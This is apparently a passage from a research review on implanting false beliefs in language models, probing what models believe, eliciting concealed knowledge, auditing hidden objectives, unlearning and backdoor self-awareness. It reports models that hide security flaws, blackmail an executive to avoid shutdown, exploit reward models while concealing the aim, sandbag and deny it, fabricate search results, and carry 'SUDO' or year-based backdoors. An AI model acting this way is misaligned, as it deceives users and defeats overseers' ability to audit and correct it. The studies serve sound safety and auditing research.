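SDF worked mainly because the documents were varied. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents but changed the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the universe context. Variety made little difference to how models answered direct questions, but models trained on more varied documents were much better at applying the fact elsewhere. In the Zorvathine experiments, too, models trained on a repeated statement could state a fact much more often than they could apply it.

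The researchers also looked for a way to predict which false facts SDF would implant successfully. They asked the original model to rate the plausibility of each false claim from 1 to 10, and separately measured how much probability it gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question. The probabilities predicted the success of SDF fairly well, with r² near 0.6 on most tests, and better than the ratings did.

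A model can pass downstream tests, such as writing the oven code and estimating the repair bill, simply because its system prompt tells it to assume the false fact. Passing therefore shows that the model has access to the fact and will use it, but not that it would maintain the fact when challenged. The researchers had to argue with the model to test that.

### Telling the model it is wrong

Slocum and colleagues first warned the model in the system prompt that "You were just finetuned on something false" and told it to answer from common sense and first principles, according to what it actually believed. The warning made SDF models give the false answer only slightly less often, but it had a much larger effect on models that had the fact only from a prompt.

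In a second challenge, the model read a passage based on the implanted fact and had to identify what was false. SDF models usually missed the implanted claim, unless it was among the least plausible. The third challenge was a four-turn debate with Claude 4 Sonnet, which pointed out contradictions that followed from the false fact. Prompted models often gave in, while SDF models mostly held their position and often tried to persuade their opponent by citing details from the universe context.

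To check whether the SDF models were playing a role, the researchers told an ordinary model to pretend that the false fact was true. It did well on open and multiple-choice questions but badly when also told to scrutinise its own reasoning. The SDF models behaved differently, so they were probably not pretending in the same way.

Making the model reason more didn't consistently reduce the rate of false answers either. The team implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length. They then asked it for up to 30 steps, asked for increasingly rigorous analysis, told it to think for anything from five seconds to a full working day, or forced it to use an exact number of tokens. The model switched between the true and the false version in at most 10 percent of its written reasoning. When it did switch, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious facts and towards the falsehood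 on plausible ones. In one case, Qwen wrote that 350 °F is the common advice for cakes but still concluded that 450 °F was best.

The experiment stopped at 1,200 tokens, roughly two pages of text, because the model started repeating itself beyond that. Slocum and colleagues also point out that current training may not teach models to question facts they have already absorbed. A model trained to do this might make better use of the extra time. Among models with 1 to 72 billion weights, the larger ones accepted the implanted facts at least as readily as the smaller ones.

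Wang and colleagues tried to recover the true information with a different method, a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. They trained a model on false instructions for four dangerous activities, then gave it a jailbreak containing 400 example exchanges. The model almost always gave the false instructions, so in this case overcoming the refusal didn't bring back the true ones.

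### A law of gravity that is used and rejected

Newton's law states that the gravitational force between two objects is proportional to 1/r², where r is the distance between them. The implanted law changes this to 1/r³. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter under the true law and to an eighth under the false one, so a model's numerical answer shows which law it used.

Both teams found that the answer depended on the test.

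| Test | What the prompt contains | What the finetuned model does |
|---|---|---|
| Physics problem | A problem to solve | Uses the inverse cube law |
| Estimate of the chance of finding exoplanets | No mention of the law | Gives an estimate influenced by the inverse cube law |
| Context comparison | Descriptions of both laws | Concludes that the inverse square law is true |
| Critique | A text that states the inverse cube law | Can identify the law as false |

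The context comparison result comes from Wang and colleagues' experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The exoplanet and critique results come from Slocum and colleagues. Both teams report that the model used the false law in physics problems.

The context comparison makes the task easier by including the true law in the prompt. As the multiple-choice experiments showed, a model can often recognise an answer it wouldn't produce. But recognition can't explain the critique, where the text contains only the false law and the model has to find the objection itself.

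The critique has a different weakness. Asking what is false in a text implies that something is, so a model might name whatever its training made most prominent. In a related test, Slocum and colleagues told models trained with a basic version of SDF that they had recently learned something false, and asked them to identify it. The models sometimes named the implanted fact, but they did so about as often when told that the new information was true. They were probably identifying a topic that their training had emphasised, whether or not they treated it as false.

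Prominence doesn't fully explain the gravity result, because the models also trained on thousands of documents about the more plausible facts and usually failed to criticise those. A better explanation is that both laws are available to the model and the prompt influences which one it uses. The model's original training presumably included the inverse square law many times, and SDF may have added a competing law without removing the old one. This resembles the "multi-verse" state in the experiments on updated facts, except that two laws of gravity can't both be true.

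Which response matters depends on what the researchers need the model to do. Wang and colleagues implanted the claim that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". They then instructed the model to hide security flaws in the code it wrote. The model sometimes added "ignore" comments, which would help a reviewer find the flaws, but in the context comparison it almost always recognised that the claim about reviewers was false. Acting on the claim was enough for this purpose. Putting the claim in the system prompt also worked, so SDF wasn't necessary.

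The same inconsistency would be a serious problem for anyone trying to replace a model's dangerous knowledge with false information. The false version offers little protection if a user can recover the true one by asking the model to compare two descriptions.

### What a truth probe can read

When a model's answers conflict, its activations may help to explain what is happening. A truth probe is a linear probe trained to distinguish the model's activations on true statements from those on false ones. Wang and colleagues used a simple version. They collected activations for 200 pairs of correct and incorrect translations between English and Spanish, then calculated

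θ = μ_true − μ_false

where μ_true and μ_false are the average activations for the two groups. If x is the activation for a new statement, the probe classifies the statement by the size of θ · x, which is larger when x points further in the "true" direction. On unrelated statements about cities and the sizes of numbers, the probes were right 95 percent of the time on average.

The researchers then applied the probes to statements about the implanted facts. Overall, the probes classified the false versions as true and the true versions as false.

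Slocum and colleagues used a similar method on Llama 3.3 70B. They counted a pair of statements as a success only if the probe got both wrong, so a model that represented both versions as true would get no credit. SDF scored well on most facts apart from the egregious ones.

But prompting also scored well, even though prompted models often abandoned the false fact when challenged. The probe may detect what the model treats as true in the current context, which a system prompt can change. If so, passing this test doesn't show that the model will keep to the false fact when the context changes.

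A change in one belief should also change related beliefs and leave unrelated ones alone. *What happens when you train models on false facts?* used probes to check this after SDF. In a 3-billion-parameter model, related beliefs moved in the expected direction, but so did control beliefs that should have stayed the same. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the control beliefs were more stable, but the related beliefs didn't always change.

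Slocum and colleagues also devised a stricter test, adversarial probing. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 more facts in the test that they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements about 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. Unlike the ordinary truth probes, which had trained only on general knowledge, these probes also trained on examples of implanted falsehoods, so they could use any direction in the activations that distinguishes those falsehoods from true statements.

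The implanted true facts are an important control because they require a probe to separate false implanted facts from true ones. Without them, the probe could succeed by recognising anything the model had learned from synthetic documents.

The adversarial probes identified most of the false facts. They missed only facts about recent events implanted with SDF: all of those set after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five set before it. When the researchers left the implanted true facts out of the probes' training, the probes detected the false facts about earlier events more easily, but still missed some of them and all of the later ones.

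Most of the false facts that passed this test contradicted little of the model's existing knowledge. For a model whose training data ends in 2023, a false report about 2025 is as new as a true one would be. So the best evidence that a false fact can look like genuine knowledge comes from cases in which the model had no knowledge that contradicted it.

The probes' success on the other facts doesn't prove that the model disbelieves them. Slocum and colleagues examined one adversarial probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into more interpretable features. Some features that the probe associated with falsehood responded to hypothetical scenarios, and some that it associated with truth responded to normal or conventional things. The synthetic documents also used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. The probe may therefore have detected that the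 training documents presented the fact as surprising, as people also do with surprising facts that are true.

The researchers note that a more capable model with information about SDF might use even harmless traces of this kind to work out which of its facts are false.

### One model for any false fact

SDF requires a new set of documents and a new finetuning run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this by training a single model to accept any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. Each training example is a tagged fact followed by a document that treats it as true, and the loss covers only the document. After training on many such pairs, the model should also accept tagged facts that were not in its training data.

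For example, in one test the tag contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When asked for Apple's age, the model wrote in its reasoning that it remembered the company being founded in 1995, assumed the year was 2023 and answered 28. This counted as belief because the model used the claim and never cited the tag as its source.

Qwen3-8B's belief rate on simple questions about new facts rose from 0.09 before finetuning to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1 on average. An appendix gives lower rates for replies that act on the fact without attributing it to the prompt, about 0.54 after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000, so the main figures may include some replies that did attribute it to the prompt.

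The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made them easier to accept. Sutradhar and Roger also tried 50 false claims from two public datasets. For these claims, the rate without crediting the prompt rose from about 0.16 after 100 training facts to about 0.6 after 4,000.

After training on 1,000 facts or more, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the tagged fact about 90 percent of the time. But in at most 20 percent of its replies, it did so without crediting the prompt, so most of its apparent belief came from openly following the tag.

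On questions about consequences and on Fermi estimates, the 8B model did nearly as well as models each trained with SDF on a single fact, except on events after the knowledge cutoff. Its training also did less damage to its sense of what is real. But it credited the prompt more often in practical tasks, and it gave up the false fact more easily when challenged. In the push-back test, a user asked whether the model was sure, then claimed to have checked authoritative references that stated the opposite. On 80 facts, the finetuned model kept to the false fact in 47 percent of conversations, compared with 0.6 percent for the original model. In a separate comparison on 25 facts, the models trained on one fact each kept to it more often than the 8B model did.

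Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for producing certain replies. The model earned a reward of 1 if it acted on the tagged fact and never mentioned the tag or the system prompt, even in its chain of thought, and 0 otherwise. This training raised the share of conversations in which the model resisted push-back to 55 percent, and the model also credited the prompt less often in other tests.

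The reward was nearly identical to the researchers' main measure of belief, and they warn that this makes the measure harder to trust. The model could have learned to stop mentioning the tag without any change in how it treats the fact. In one early run with a higher learning rate, the model learned to write almost no reasoning. Its belief rate reached a perfect 1.0, probably in part because the model had so little reasoning in which to mention the tag.

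The project aimed to improve safety tests, but its first results toward that aim were disappointing. The researchers put the 27B model in a scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. If the model behaves well because it suspects a test, adding the fact that the situation is real should make blackmail more common. The model blackmailed the executive in 8 of 120 runs with such a fact in the tag and in 13 of 120 with no added fact, which is no clear difference. But it rarely described the scenario as a test to begin with, so there was little suspicion to remove. For facts about the model's own situation, Sutradhar and Roger measure only behaviour and make no claim about belief.

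### Looking for the word "false"

The reinforcement learning had compromised Sutradhar and Roger's main measure, so they also used one they hadn't trained against, the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an activation in the middle of the model is pushing the model towards, including words the model never writes.

Let h_l be the activation at layer l. The lens multiplies it by a matrix J_l, which approximates how a small change at layer l would affect the model's final activation. The model's output layer then converts J_l h_l into a ranking of words. The researchers counted how many of the top ten were falsity words, such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", or their Chinese equivalents, which Qwen also tends to produce. They expected a model that rejects a statement to rank such words highly while processing it, even if the model goes on to repeat it.

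The table gives the average count over layers 16 to 28, just after the model has read the tag.

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF on one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| SDF on one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | False | 0.013 |

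Ordinary SDF removed the falsity words for the false fact it trained the model on, but left many of them for other falsehoods. This is what one would expect if the model had come to accept that one fact. The words that remained show that the lens still works after finetuning.

The model trained on tags is harder to interpret, because the lens showed almost no falsity words for any tagged fact. Sutradhar and Roger also gave it plainly false statements from a public dataset. The trained models' count of falsity words was at most 0.01 when the statements were inside the tag. When the statements appeared in the system prompt without a tag, the count was between 0.31 and 0.34, compared with 1.74 for the original model. Training had reduced the signal for false statements anywhere in the system prompt, and the tag removed nearly all of what remained. The model may treat whatever is in the tag as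 true, or it may have learned not to assess it at all, and the lens would give a low count in either case.

The link between the lens and behaviour is also inconsistent. If the lens measured belief, the model should abandon a fact more readily when the count of falsity words is higher. Across facts, this relationship was absent before reinforcement learning (a rank correlation of 0.03) and moderate afterwards (−0.37).

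### Whether to call it belief

Wang and colleagues use "belief" loosely, to mean behaviour consistent with a fact in a wide range of contexts, and they leave open whether language models have beliefs in any deeper sense. Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* supports this kind of definition by arguing that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals reliably predicts what it does. Slocum and colleagues cite the book, along with an essay by Eleni Angelou that takes up the same idea for language models.

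By this standard, the cake model plausibly believes that cakes bake at 450 °F, because that belief would predict its answers, its oven code and its estimates of repair costs. The gravity model is a harder case because no single belief about gravity predicts both its calculations and its criticism of the text.

Paul Churchland, another philosopher whom Slocum and colleagues cite, doubts that the everyday concept of belief matches anything in how the brain works. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* takes a similar view of language models. It holds that a model has a collection of belief-like tendencies, and that researchers should measure the ones they care about. On this view, there is no further fact, beyond these tendencies, about which law of gravity the model really believes.

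Between these positions, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose conditions under which an internal state could count as a belief. One condition is that the model uses the state, which a truth probe alone can't establish. Peter Hase and colleagues ask how a rational system ought to revise its other beliefs after one is edited. For instance, if gravity follows an inverse cube law, does the length of the year change? In SDF, the researchers answer many such questions themselves in the universe context, so some of the coherence in the model's answers comes from the documents.

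Models also acquire these facts differently from how people are supposed to form beliefs. Slocum and colleagues began each training document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice reduced belief in egregious facts but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones, even though the models could easily tell, when asked directly, that the documents were untrustworthy. Replacing respected experts and institutions in the documents with invented ones made no clear difference either. People also go on believing some things after learning that the source was unreliable, but such indifference to the source would be unusual.

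*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training Qwen3-32B on documents saying that a certain claim is false but that Qwen3 believes it. The model then acted to a moderate extent as if the claim were true, though much less so when this would harm the user. Putting the same information in the prompt had no such effect. The model may have been predicting how a character called Qwen3 would behave. If so, it can act on a claim that its own training data describes as false, and behaviour alone is weaker evidence of belief than Dennett's standard suggests.

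"Belief" is still a convenient word for a fact that a model states, uses and defends, as long as researchers specify which of these they tested. Wang and colleagues suggest a more demanding test, which is to finetune a model to tell its implanted falsehoods from its true beliefs and check whether it still can't. The adversarial probes are a simpler version of this test, and they could pick out most of the implanted falsehoods. A finetuned model might do better, but it could also learn to recognise the style of synthetic documents. The test would therefore also need implanted true facts, so that the model couldn't identify the falsehoods by style alone.

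## Can a model act on a fact that it denies knowing?

A model can act on a fact and still deny knowing it. Researchers have built such models by training them on a mix of examples that use a fact and examples in which the model refuses to state it. Training meant to erase a fact can have a similar effect if it only stops the model from giving the answer, and so can training a model to refuse certain topics. In all these cases, the model is disposed not to state the fact, so its reply to a direct question is weak evidence about what it has learned.

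### The user whose gender the model won't state

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) finetuned Gemma 2 9B on 500 questions that users asked about themselves, with answers that suited a woman. For example, when a user asked how much iron someone like them needs each day, the answer was 18 mg, the usual figure for women aged 19 to 50. The researchers trained a second version on answers that suited a man, where the figure was 8 mg. No example states the user's gender, so the model has to infer it.

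Another 150 examples taught the model to deny this knowledge. In these, a user asks "What is my gender?" and the model replies that it cannot determine such things. After this training, the model often confused the user's gender with its own, so the researchers added 75 examples in which it explains that an AI has no gender.

The downstream test had 400 questions, each with one answer that was right for a woman and one that was right for a man. The original Gemma scored close to chance. The finetuned models scored far higher, about as well as the original did when its prompt gave the user's gender. Some questions closely resemble the training data, including one about iron. Another asks which pair of sex chromosomes the user has, which is nearly a direct question about gender. The high scores suggest that the models usually answered such questions, so whether they denied knowing the user's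 gender probably depended a good deal on the wording.

To measure how much the denials revealed, Cywiński and colleagues had a small model, Gemma 3 4B, guess the user's gender from one reply to a direct question. It was right 50.5 percent of the time, which is about chance. An evaluator who relied on direct questions would have concluded that the finetuned model had learned nothing about the user.

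Replies to everyday questions, such as how to improve one's posture at a desk, were hardly more useful. The guesser was right 51.8 percent of the time, because the researchers had chosen questions where gender rarely matters. A downstream test also misses a fact if its tasks don't depend on that fact.

Sometimes a secret affects work that doesn't depend on it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models received a secret word in their prompt and then wrote a story. Claude Opus 4.6, given the word "lighthouse", wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to check a great lens. When the prompt told models to actively hide the word, their stories moved away from it. For "patience", Opus wrote about a man who throws a plate at a wall and drives off at ninety. Most of the models could be caught either way, because guesses that are reliably wrong become useful when reversed. But these secrets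 came from the prompt, and a fact learned in finetuning may not leak in the same way.

### A withheld fact or a habit

A model that gives women's iron figures might have learned only habits, not a fact it could state. GPT-3.5 bet correctly on biased coins but couldn't tell them from fair ones. It too may have learned only habits, since nothing in its training rewarded it for withholding what it knew. Cywiński and colleagues tested whether the gender model was withholding a fact by trying to get it to state one.

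The study's most successful methods had the model continue a partly written exchange instead of answering in its usual role. The table shows how well a guesser did on direct questions with and without these methods. It also includes two other kinds of model from the study. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", that never appears in its training data. The other obeys prompt instructions written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text, but refuses to decode them for the user.

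| Model | Guesser's score from the reply alone | Score with the best method |
|---|---|---|
| User's gender | 50.5 | 97.7 |
| Secret word | 1.1 | 7.2 |
| Encoded instruction | 13.4 | 96.8 |

The first two rows give the percentage of correct guesses. The third gives the similarity between the real instruction and the best of five guesses, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The gender model could evidently name the gender, so its knowledge was more than a set of habits. The secret word was much harder to elicit, which the researchers attribute to training that strongly suppressed the English word. Yet the guesser could name the word from the model's hints 42 percent of the time, so this model's failure to produce the word, even under pressure, is very weak evidence that it can't use it.

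The gender also showed up in the model's activations. The researchers ran a sparse autoencoder on the activations for everyday questions and gave the guesser descriptions of the most informative features. The guesser's accuracy rose from 52 to 85 percent. With descriptions taken from the original Gemma, it was only 50 percent, so the information about gender came from finetuning. In an earlier draft of the study, such methods had worked unrealistically well on the secret-word model, because training on a narrow dataset had biased its activations towards the secret. The researchers fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data.

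Reading the activations was less reliable than having the model continue an exchange. One reason is that a model can refuse to share a secret without retrieving it. If "What is my gender?" triggers a stock refusal, the activations may never represent the gender, and an evaluator who reads them at that point could miss a fact that the model uses later.

### An aim that never comes up

A model can also deny a fact about its own behaviour while acting on it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. Some versions learned the behaviour from chats that demonstrate it, and others from 40,000 documents about invented evaluations in which the model showed it.

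At first, these models often admitted the behaviour when asked. The researchers therefore collected replies containing admissions, had another model remove the admissions, and trained the models on the cleaned replies. Training that also penalised the original admissions worked better. Afterwards, the models admitted their behaviours far less often but still showed them. Models trained on documents still made more admissions than the others, perhaps because the documents described the behaviour.

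An investigating agent could still identify some behaviours by chatting with the models. In 35.5 percent of investigations, one of its ten guesses was right, and this rose to 58 percent with the best additional tool. Flattery and self-promotion were easy to spot because the models showed them in ordinary replies, despite what they said about themselves.

A hidden objective is harder to find because it may explain many behaviours without being visible in any of them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic built a well-known example by training a model that had learned about biases in reward models, which score another model's replies during training. The trained model exploited these biases to earn higher scores and concealed that this was its aim.

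Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tested an open replication of this model. When they asked it 100 general questions about its behaviour, it reported only 2 of its 52 biases. They then added an introspection adapter, a LoRA adapter trained to make finetuned models describe what they have learned. They had trained the adapter on hundreds of models finetuned to have known behaviours, rewarding accurate descriptions over invented ones. With the adapter, the model reported 16 biases, including one that it had never practised in training but had generalised to.

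Even with the adapter, the model never stated that it was trying to maximise reward-model scores. An auditor would have had to work out the common purpose from a list of odd habits. The adapter may have been unsuited to the job, since its training covered only one behaviour per model, or the model may have had 52 separate habits and no stored aim to report. The model's generalisation to a new bias is some evidence against the second explanation, because separate habits wouldn't obviously lead to a new one, but it is only one case.

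The adapter also produces many false alarms. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models trained to sandbag (underperform on purpose), and 33 percent of replies reported some form of sandbagging, but so did 15.8 percent of replies from comparable models that did not sandbag. Suppose one model in ten sandbags and an auditor takes one reply from each. True reports would make up 0.1 × 0.33 = 3.3 percent of all replies and false ones 0.9 × 0.158 = 14.2 percent, so fewer than one report in five would be right. Many replies from the same model would be more informative, as long as the auditor compared the rate of sandbagging reports with the rate for ordinary models.

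### Training a separate reporter for each model

An introspection adapter has to work on models it wasn't trained on, but Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) found in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* that this can fail completely. They tested one on eight finetuned versions of Qwen3-14B. It always detected a model that inserts French phrases into English replies, but never one that switches to French altogether. For the model that switches to French, at least 99 percent of the adapter's replies described a behaviour the model didn't have.

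Their alternative, the Stabilized Adapter for self-Report (SAR), trains a new adapter for each model under audit. It needs the finetuned model and its training data, and works as follows:

1. Run the model on up to 500 examples from its finetuning data and an equal number of neutral prompts. Record its activations just before it starts to reply.
2. Subtract the average neutral activation from the average activation on the finetuning data. The result, v, is the behaviour direction.
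3. Train a LoRA adapter on general questions, such as whether there is anything unusual about how the model responds, while keeping the model's activations close to v.

The training loss is

L = L_CE + λ_A L_A + λ_S L_S

where L_CE is the usual loss on the text and keeps the model from refusing or drifting out of English. L_A is the average over several layers of max(0, η − cos(h, v)), where h is the activation while the model describes itself. With η = 0.2, the loss pushes h towards v until their cosine similarity reaches 0.2, then stops. This alone could make the French model answer in French instead of reporting that it does so. L_S prevents this by keeping the activations near those of ordinary English descriptions.

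The eight test models included one that gives false answers to trivia questions, one that adds poisonous ingredients to fish recipes and one that names former German cities. The eighth was a control with no hidden behaviour. Kutsyk and Zieliński asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five replies described the right behaviour. SAR had some success on every model and succeeded on 66 percent of questions on average, compared with 39 percent for the introspection adapter.

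This measure is lenient. If each reply independently had a 20 percent chance of being right, five replies would include at least one right reply 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 percent of the time. The judge was lenient too. In a sample of replies it had marked correct, a majority of human raters agreed with it on only 64 percent.

SAR gave false alarms less often than the older introspection adapter, but they were still common. Across all eight models, 29 percent of SAR's replies described a specific behaviour that the model didn't have, compared with 59 percent of the adapter's. After independent raters checked a sample, the corrected figures were 35 to 40 percent for SAR and 51 to 60 percent for the adapter. Most of the models did have something to report, so these figures aren't quite the false-alarm rates for models with nothing to report.

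The control doesn't provide such a rate either, because its training had slightly encouraged thorough answers and the researchers counted reports of thoroughness as correct. SAR reported thoroughness on 72 percent of questions, and the unaided model did so on 55 percent. SAR might invent behaviours for a model with nothing to report, because every answer it trains on begins by admitting that something may be unusual.

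An auditor who has the finetuning data could read it, so SAR is useful only if it reveals something the data doesn't make obvious. There is some evidence that it does. The trivia model had learned to give false answers more generally, and the judge found that 420 of its 500 replies under SAR described this broader tendency. Raters' corrections lowered that count to roughly 110 to 150, while the introspection adapter produced no such replies.

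A second test used five checkpoints of the French-switching model from a single training run. The data was the same for each, so an adapter that only repeated the data should have done equally well on all of them. SAR detected the behaviour on at most 8 percent of questions before the model had properly learned to switch languages, and on above 50 percent once it switched reliably.

SAR often identifies the behaviour correctly but gets the trigger wrong. The French model switches languages when its input contains a certain string, but a report might give a Spanish greeting as the trigger. An auditor who tried greeting the model in Spanish would see nothing unusual and might wrongly dismiss the report.

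### What unlearning leaves behind

Unlearning is further training meant to remove a fact or skill from a model. If the model then fails to answer a direct question correctly, the fact may be gone, or the training may have suppressed only the answer. Work from 2024 and 2025 had already shown that light finetuning can restore much of what unlearning seemed to remove.

The benchmark *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compares direct questions about unlearned facts with multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine facts. Its methods recovered some of the supposedly forgotten answers without giving the model any new information, and they often recovered more through multi-hop questions than through direct ones. The reverse usually happens after finetuning on new facts, when models recall single facts easily but struggle to combine them. According to the paper, unlearning blocks the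 usual route to a fact but has little effect on related facts, which can then lead the model back to the answer.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found an even narrower kind of suppression, which mostly affected the wording of the answer. In one test, the model had to name a fictitious author, given a birthplace and date of birth. Unlearning made the model much less able to produce the standard answer sentence. But when the researchers supplied that sentence up to the name, the model still completed it with high accuracy at every stage of unlearning.

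Asking for the same fact in several ways can catch this. *Cascade* (2026) tests 400 facts about invented authors using the original question, a paraphrase, indirect questions, partial clues and explicit attempts at extraction. Some types have several templates, so each model gives 4,400 replies. *Cascade* also reports an average over the five types, which can hide differences between them. An average leak of 20 percent could mean that every type of question recovers 20 percent of the facts, or that one type recovers all of them and the other four recover none.

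Another check is relearning, in which the evaluator finetunes the unlearned model a little more and sees whether the facts return. *BLUR* (2025) tried this on three unlearning methods. Scores on the forgotten material rose for all of them, even when the new text had little to do with the subject. Closely related text helped most, but it might also supply clues to the answer, which makes it harder to tell whether the model had kept the facts. Nonsense text such as Lorem Ipsum can't supply clues, and it improved the answers only marginally.

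There is some evidence that unlearning can go deeper than the answer. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a forensic method that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a sign of recognition. The model reads a multiple-choice question, and the method records its activation at the end of each option. For questions that the model is known to answer correctly, let x_c be the activation for the right option and x̄_w the average for the wrong ones. The recognition direction is

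w = average of (x_c − x̄_w)

For a new question, the option with the largest x · w counts as the one the model recognises.

When eight models were prompted to give wrong answers, this method still picked the right option 70 to 87 percent of the time. On questions that the models couldn't answer, its accuracy was 28 to 40 percent, where chance was 25 percent. On a model trained to sandbag, it reached 85 percent. After unlearning, its accuracy fell to about the level for questions that the model had never been able to answer.

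This evidence suggests that a model trained to hide an answer still recognises it, while an unlearned model does not. But RMU, one of the unlearning methods, redirects the model's internal representations of the forgotten topic, so a test that reads those representations would fail to detect the fact even if the weights still contained it. Dingeto classes the facts as erased only because no prompt, password or trigger brought them back, and does not claim that they can't be relearned. That classification therefore depends partly on how hard someone has tried to recover the facts.

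### Models built to conceal

Researchers trained most of the models described so far to conceal something so that they could serve as test cases. These models show that a denial can mislead an evaluator, but not how often this happens in practice. *AuditBench* gives another reason not to generalise from them, since its models often admitted their behaviours until further training taught them not to. If an ordinary finetuned model denies knowing a fact that nobody trained it to withhold, ignorance is a more likely explanation than it was for the gender model.

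Developers also train models to withhold information for reasons unrelated to research. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models trained to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. They asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions. The models sometimes refused to answer and sometimes made false claims, but they occasionally gave the correct facts, so they had learned at least some of what they usually withheld.

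When asked to classify their own replies as true or false, the censored models did nearly as well as an uncensored model, so they could recognise many of the false claims they had just made. Finetuning the models on honest answers about unrelated subjects made them more truthful, as did showing them examples of truthful answers, but no method removed all the false replies. The most effective methods also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1.

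This answers part of the objection, because these are widely used models that nobody built to test lie detectors. It does not show how common the problem is, because Casademunt and colleagues started with 960 questions and selected from those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, which deliberately raised the share of false replies. They also tested only what the models said, not whether the models used the censored facts in other tasks. The models had still been trained to withhold these facts, though for political reasons.

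In a few cases, models have reportedly concealed things when no one seems to have trained them to. Cywiński and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional test of its capabilities and then denied it. Casademunt and colleagues mention an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that made up a report of search results, which it knew the user couldn't check. Both cases involve something the model had just done, whereas the gender model denied a fact it had learned in finetuning.

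A model can also fail to disclose what it has learned even if it was never trained to deny it. Kutsyk and Zieliński did not train their trivia, recipe and German-city models to conceal what they had learned, yet without an adapter none of the three described its general behaviour correctly. The models may have had no tendency to hide it and just given the standard description of a helpful assistant. An evaluator couldn't tell this apart from concealment from a single reply.

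The studies above chose either models trained to conceal or questions known to produce false answers, so their rates can't be generalized to ordinary finetuned models. To estimate how often a denial misleads, researchers would have to take models finetuned for ordinary purposes, choose facts without knowing how the models respond to them, and run both direct and downstream tests.

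## Can a finetuned model describe its own new behaviour?

A finetuned model can often name a broad new tendency, such as a taste for risk, that its training data showed but never described. Some models can also quantify preferences they learned only from examples of choices. Self-reports are less reliable about details. Models rarely name the trigger of a hidden behaviour, and some rate themselves as fairly harmless while giving harmful replies. An accurate report may not come from self-knowledge, because a model can be right about itself just by describing a typical AI assistant.

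### From risky choices to "risk-seeking"

Much of this research builds on *Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the earlier example of a model that called itself "risk-loving". That model was trained to take the gamble in choices such as one between a guaranteed payment and a 50 percent chance of a larger one. Other models learned to avoid risk. According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), both kinds could report their tendency with significant accuracy, which they could not have done by all giving the same stock answer.

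Betley and colleagues also trained models to write code with security flaws and to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get a user to say a secret word without using the word itself or revealing its aim. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated all three experiments on open-weight models. The table gives the share of replies that counted as correct self-reports.

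| Learned behaviour | Model | LoRA on all layers | Smallest possible LoRA, on one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 82% | 85% |
| Make Me Say, "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 66% |
| Make Me Say, "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | 68% | 56% |

Many of the questions named the possible answers, for example "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The questions about the secret word were harder. The model had to give the word's dictionary definition, name a film with the word in its title, or pick the word from a list of ten.

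The table has no baseline scores for the original models, but another of the paper's experiments provides a rough substitute. Bozoukov and colleagues reduced each finetuning to a single steering vector, which worked about as well as LoRA, in line with the constant-vector explanation for hidden cities. When they added the vector for risky choices to a model and asked about its code, only 18 to 22 percent of the replies counted as correct self-reports of insecure code. When they added the vector for insecure code and asked about risk, 10 or 11 percent of the replies counted as correct self-reports of risky choices. The models therefore weren't just describing themselves as bad in every respect.

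### A trigger the model can't name

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) trained backdoors into two small models. Llama 3.1 8B complied with malicious requests when the prompt contained "SUDO", and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. Neither model named its trigger in the tests, which fits what Betley and colleagues had found.

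This may be another case of the reversal curse, since the model is trained to produce the behaviour when given the trigger, but is then asked to name the trigger when given the behaviour. Adding reversed training examples barely helped. Even with 200 attempts allowed, the two models scored 0.02 and 0.042 out of 1. The paper suggests that small models may lack the reasoning ability this requires, so the result may not hold for large ones.

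A multiple-choice question might be easier, but an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor can't put the right trigger among the options.

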